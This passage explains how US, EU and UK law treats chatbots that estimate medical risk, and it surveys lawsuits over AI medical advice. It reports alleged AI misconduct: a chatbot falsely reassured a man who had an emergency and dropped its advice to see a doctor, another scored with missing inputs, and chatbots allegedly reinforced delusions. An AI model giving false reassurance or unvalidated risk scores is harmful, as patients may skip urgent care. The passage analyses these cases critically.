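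Independent review is also difficult when a language model estimates the risk itself. The FDA recommends that the software include a plain-language description of the data and validation behind it and show the clinician which input values are missing. The COVID-19 chatbot would not meet the recommendation on missing values, because it entered "none" for a missing answer and still showed a score. A system that extracts facts and puts them into a published formula can meet the condition of independent review more easily, since the clinician can check each fact and repeat the calculation.

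The FDA's enforcement discretion is not evidence that a risk score works, because the agency has not examined the product. It can also withdraw that discretion later. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has at times been too strict with low-risk software, but they warn that risk scores that have not been properly validated may endanger patients.

By September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI but none with generative AI, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. A few companies can collect data from real patients without prior authorisation through a pilot programme called TEMPO. The August discussion paper may lead to specific rules, but it is neither policy nor draft guidance, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. One idea in the paper is to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.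 This makes some sense for rare misses, which may not occur even in a large trial. It is safe only if someone contacts the patients whom the system reassured, because the system's own records don't show which emergencies it missed.

The paper also suggests that products for patients may need stronger controls because patients are less able to recognise an error (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The FDA received hundreds of comments on the paper (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026).

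### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's medical device regulation covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose (Medical Device Coordination Group, 2025). Those purposes include the prediction and prognosis of disease, so a product sold to assess disease risk falls under the regulation. The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations.

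Under the regulation's Rule 11, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises to IIb if a decision based on the software could cause serious harm, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A chatbot that looks for heart attacks could easily be in class III. In December 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the regulation, and RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that they include a change to Rule 11. The current rule applies unless Parliament and the Council adopt the change.

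The AI Act adds a second set of duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties. AI covered by the device rules now has until 2 August 2028 to comply, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). The Act's Annex III lists further high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage, for which the deadline is 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. A developer whose product falls under both should plan for the earlier date. The postponement doesn't affect the device regulation, which already applies.

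The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows the term "safety component" to AI that its provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. This changes little for a chatbot that is itself a medical device, because the Act covers such products directly. According to the industry association MedTech Europe, device makers had hoped to follow one set of rules instead of two and Parliament supported them, but the Council wanted to keep both and prevailed. The European Union still allows the Commission to remove duties from the AI Act where the product rules already give equal protection.

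In the United Kingdom, medical device rules cover AI for healthcare, according to Medical Device Network. The government's announcement *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* describes a new framework that the commission recommended in September 2026. Under it, the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), would authorise new models in stages. This resembles the staged procedure above, but it is not yet law. Pathology in Practice's *Report sets out blueprint to accelerate safe AI adoption in UK healthcare* notes that the government and the MHRA would respond later.

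### A general chatbot with a disclaimer

Device law in all three places first considers what the maker intends the product to do. A company that offers a general assistant and tells users not to rely on it for diagnosis can argue that the assistant is not a medical device, even if it tells a man with chest pain that his risk is low. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview. A small firm that sells a chatbot only for chest pain may therefore need years of evidence, while a general chatbot can answer the same question for millions of people without any such evidence.

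The argument for not requiring approval of general assistants is that they have too many uses for anyone to validate them all, and that regulators don't approve search engines or encyclopaedias either. This argument weakens when people commonly use a product to decide whether to see a doctor, as 15% of US adults do with chatbots, and when its maker adds a health feature and promotes it. A disclaimer isn't decisive in US law, because the FDA can also infer intent from a product's design, advertising and distribution. Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

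MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from a UK programme for testing how to regulate AI devices, notes that the manufacturer's intent does not always determine a language model's output. A manufacturer can exclude diagnosis in its terms of use, but the model may diagnose anyway unless something stops it. A better test than reading the disclaimer is to ask the chatbot for a diagnosis a hundred times, in both long and short conversations, and count how often it gives one.

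When the chest-pain clinics add their own prompt to a vendor's model and offer the result to patients for a medical purpose, they create a new product with its own intended use, so they can't rely on the vendor's disclaimer. They may legally become the product's manufacturer, with a duty to validate it, so they should take legal advice before the pilot.

### Lawsuits over medical advice

A company whose model falls outside medical device law can still be sued. On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and helps users harm themselves and others, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes a similar suit from June. AsiaOne's *States sue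 AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the eight states rely on consumer protection laws. These laws let the states argue that OpenAI misled people about safety without first proving that ChatGPT is a medical device.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards with the help of experts. It also said it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. Its statement, as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, addresses the protection of young people but not the specific claims about medical advice.

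The Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026), from a private lawsuit, alleges that ChatGPT-4o falsely reassured a man named Scott, who had asked whether to go to hospital with a tender groin. The chatbot allegedly told him that this was very likely part of his long-standing gut and pelvic problems and "not something dangerous". He had a medical emergency hours later. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* appears to describe the same suit. It reports that the emergency was a near-fatal blood clot in the lungs, and that the chatbot first told the man to see a physician but allegedly dropped that advice in later conversations. These are one side's claims. If the transcripts confirm them, they would also show why testers should check a chatbot's later replies as well as its first.

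Developers and the clinicians who use their products also disagree about who is responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that US provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the groups believe the makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Developers are better placed to evaluate the model and its updates, which a clinic can't inspect, but they can't know how each clinic uses the tool, for instance whether nurses ignore its alarms at night. A contract should therefore name who tests each new version, who follows up the patients and who can switch the system off. Leaving this vague will be riskier for developers in the EU, where the 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that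 reach the market after 9 December 2026.
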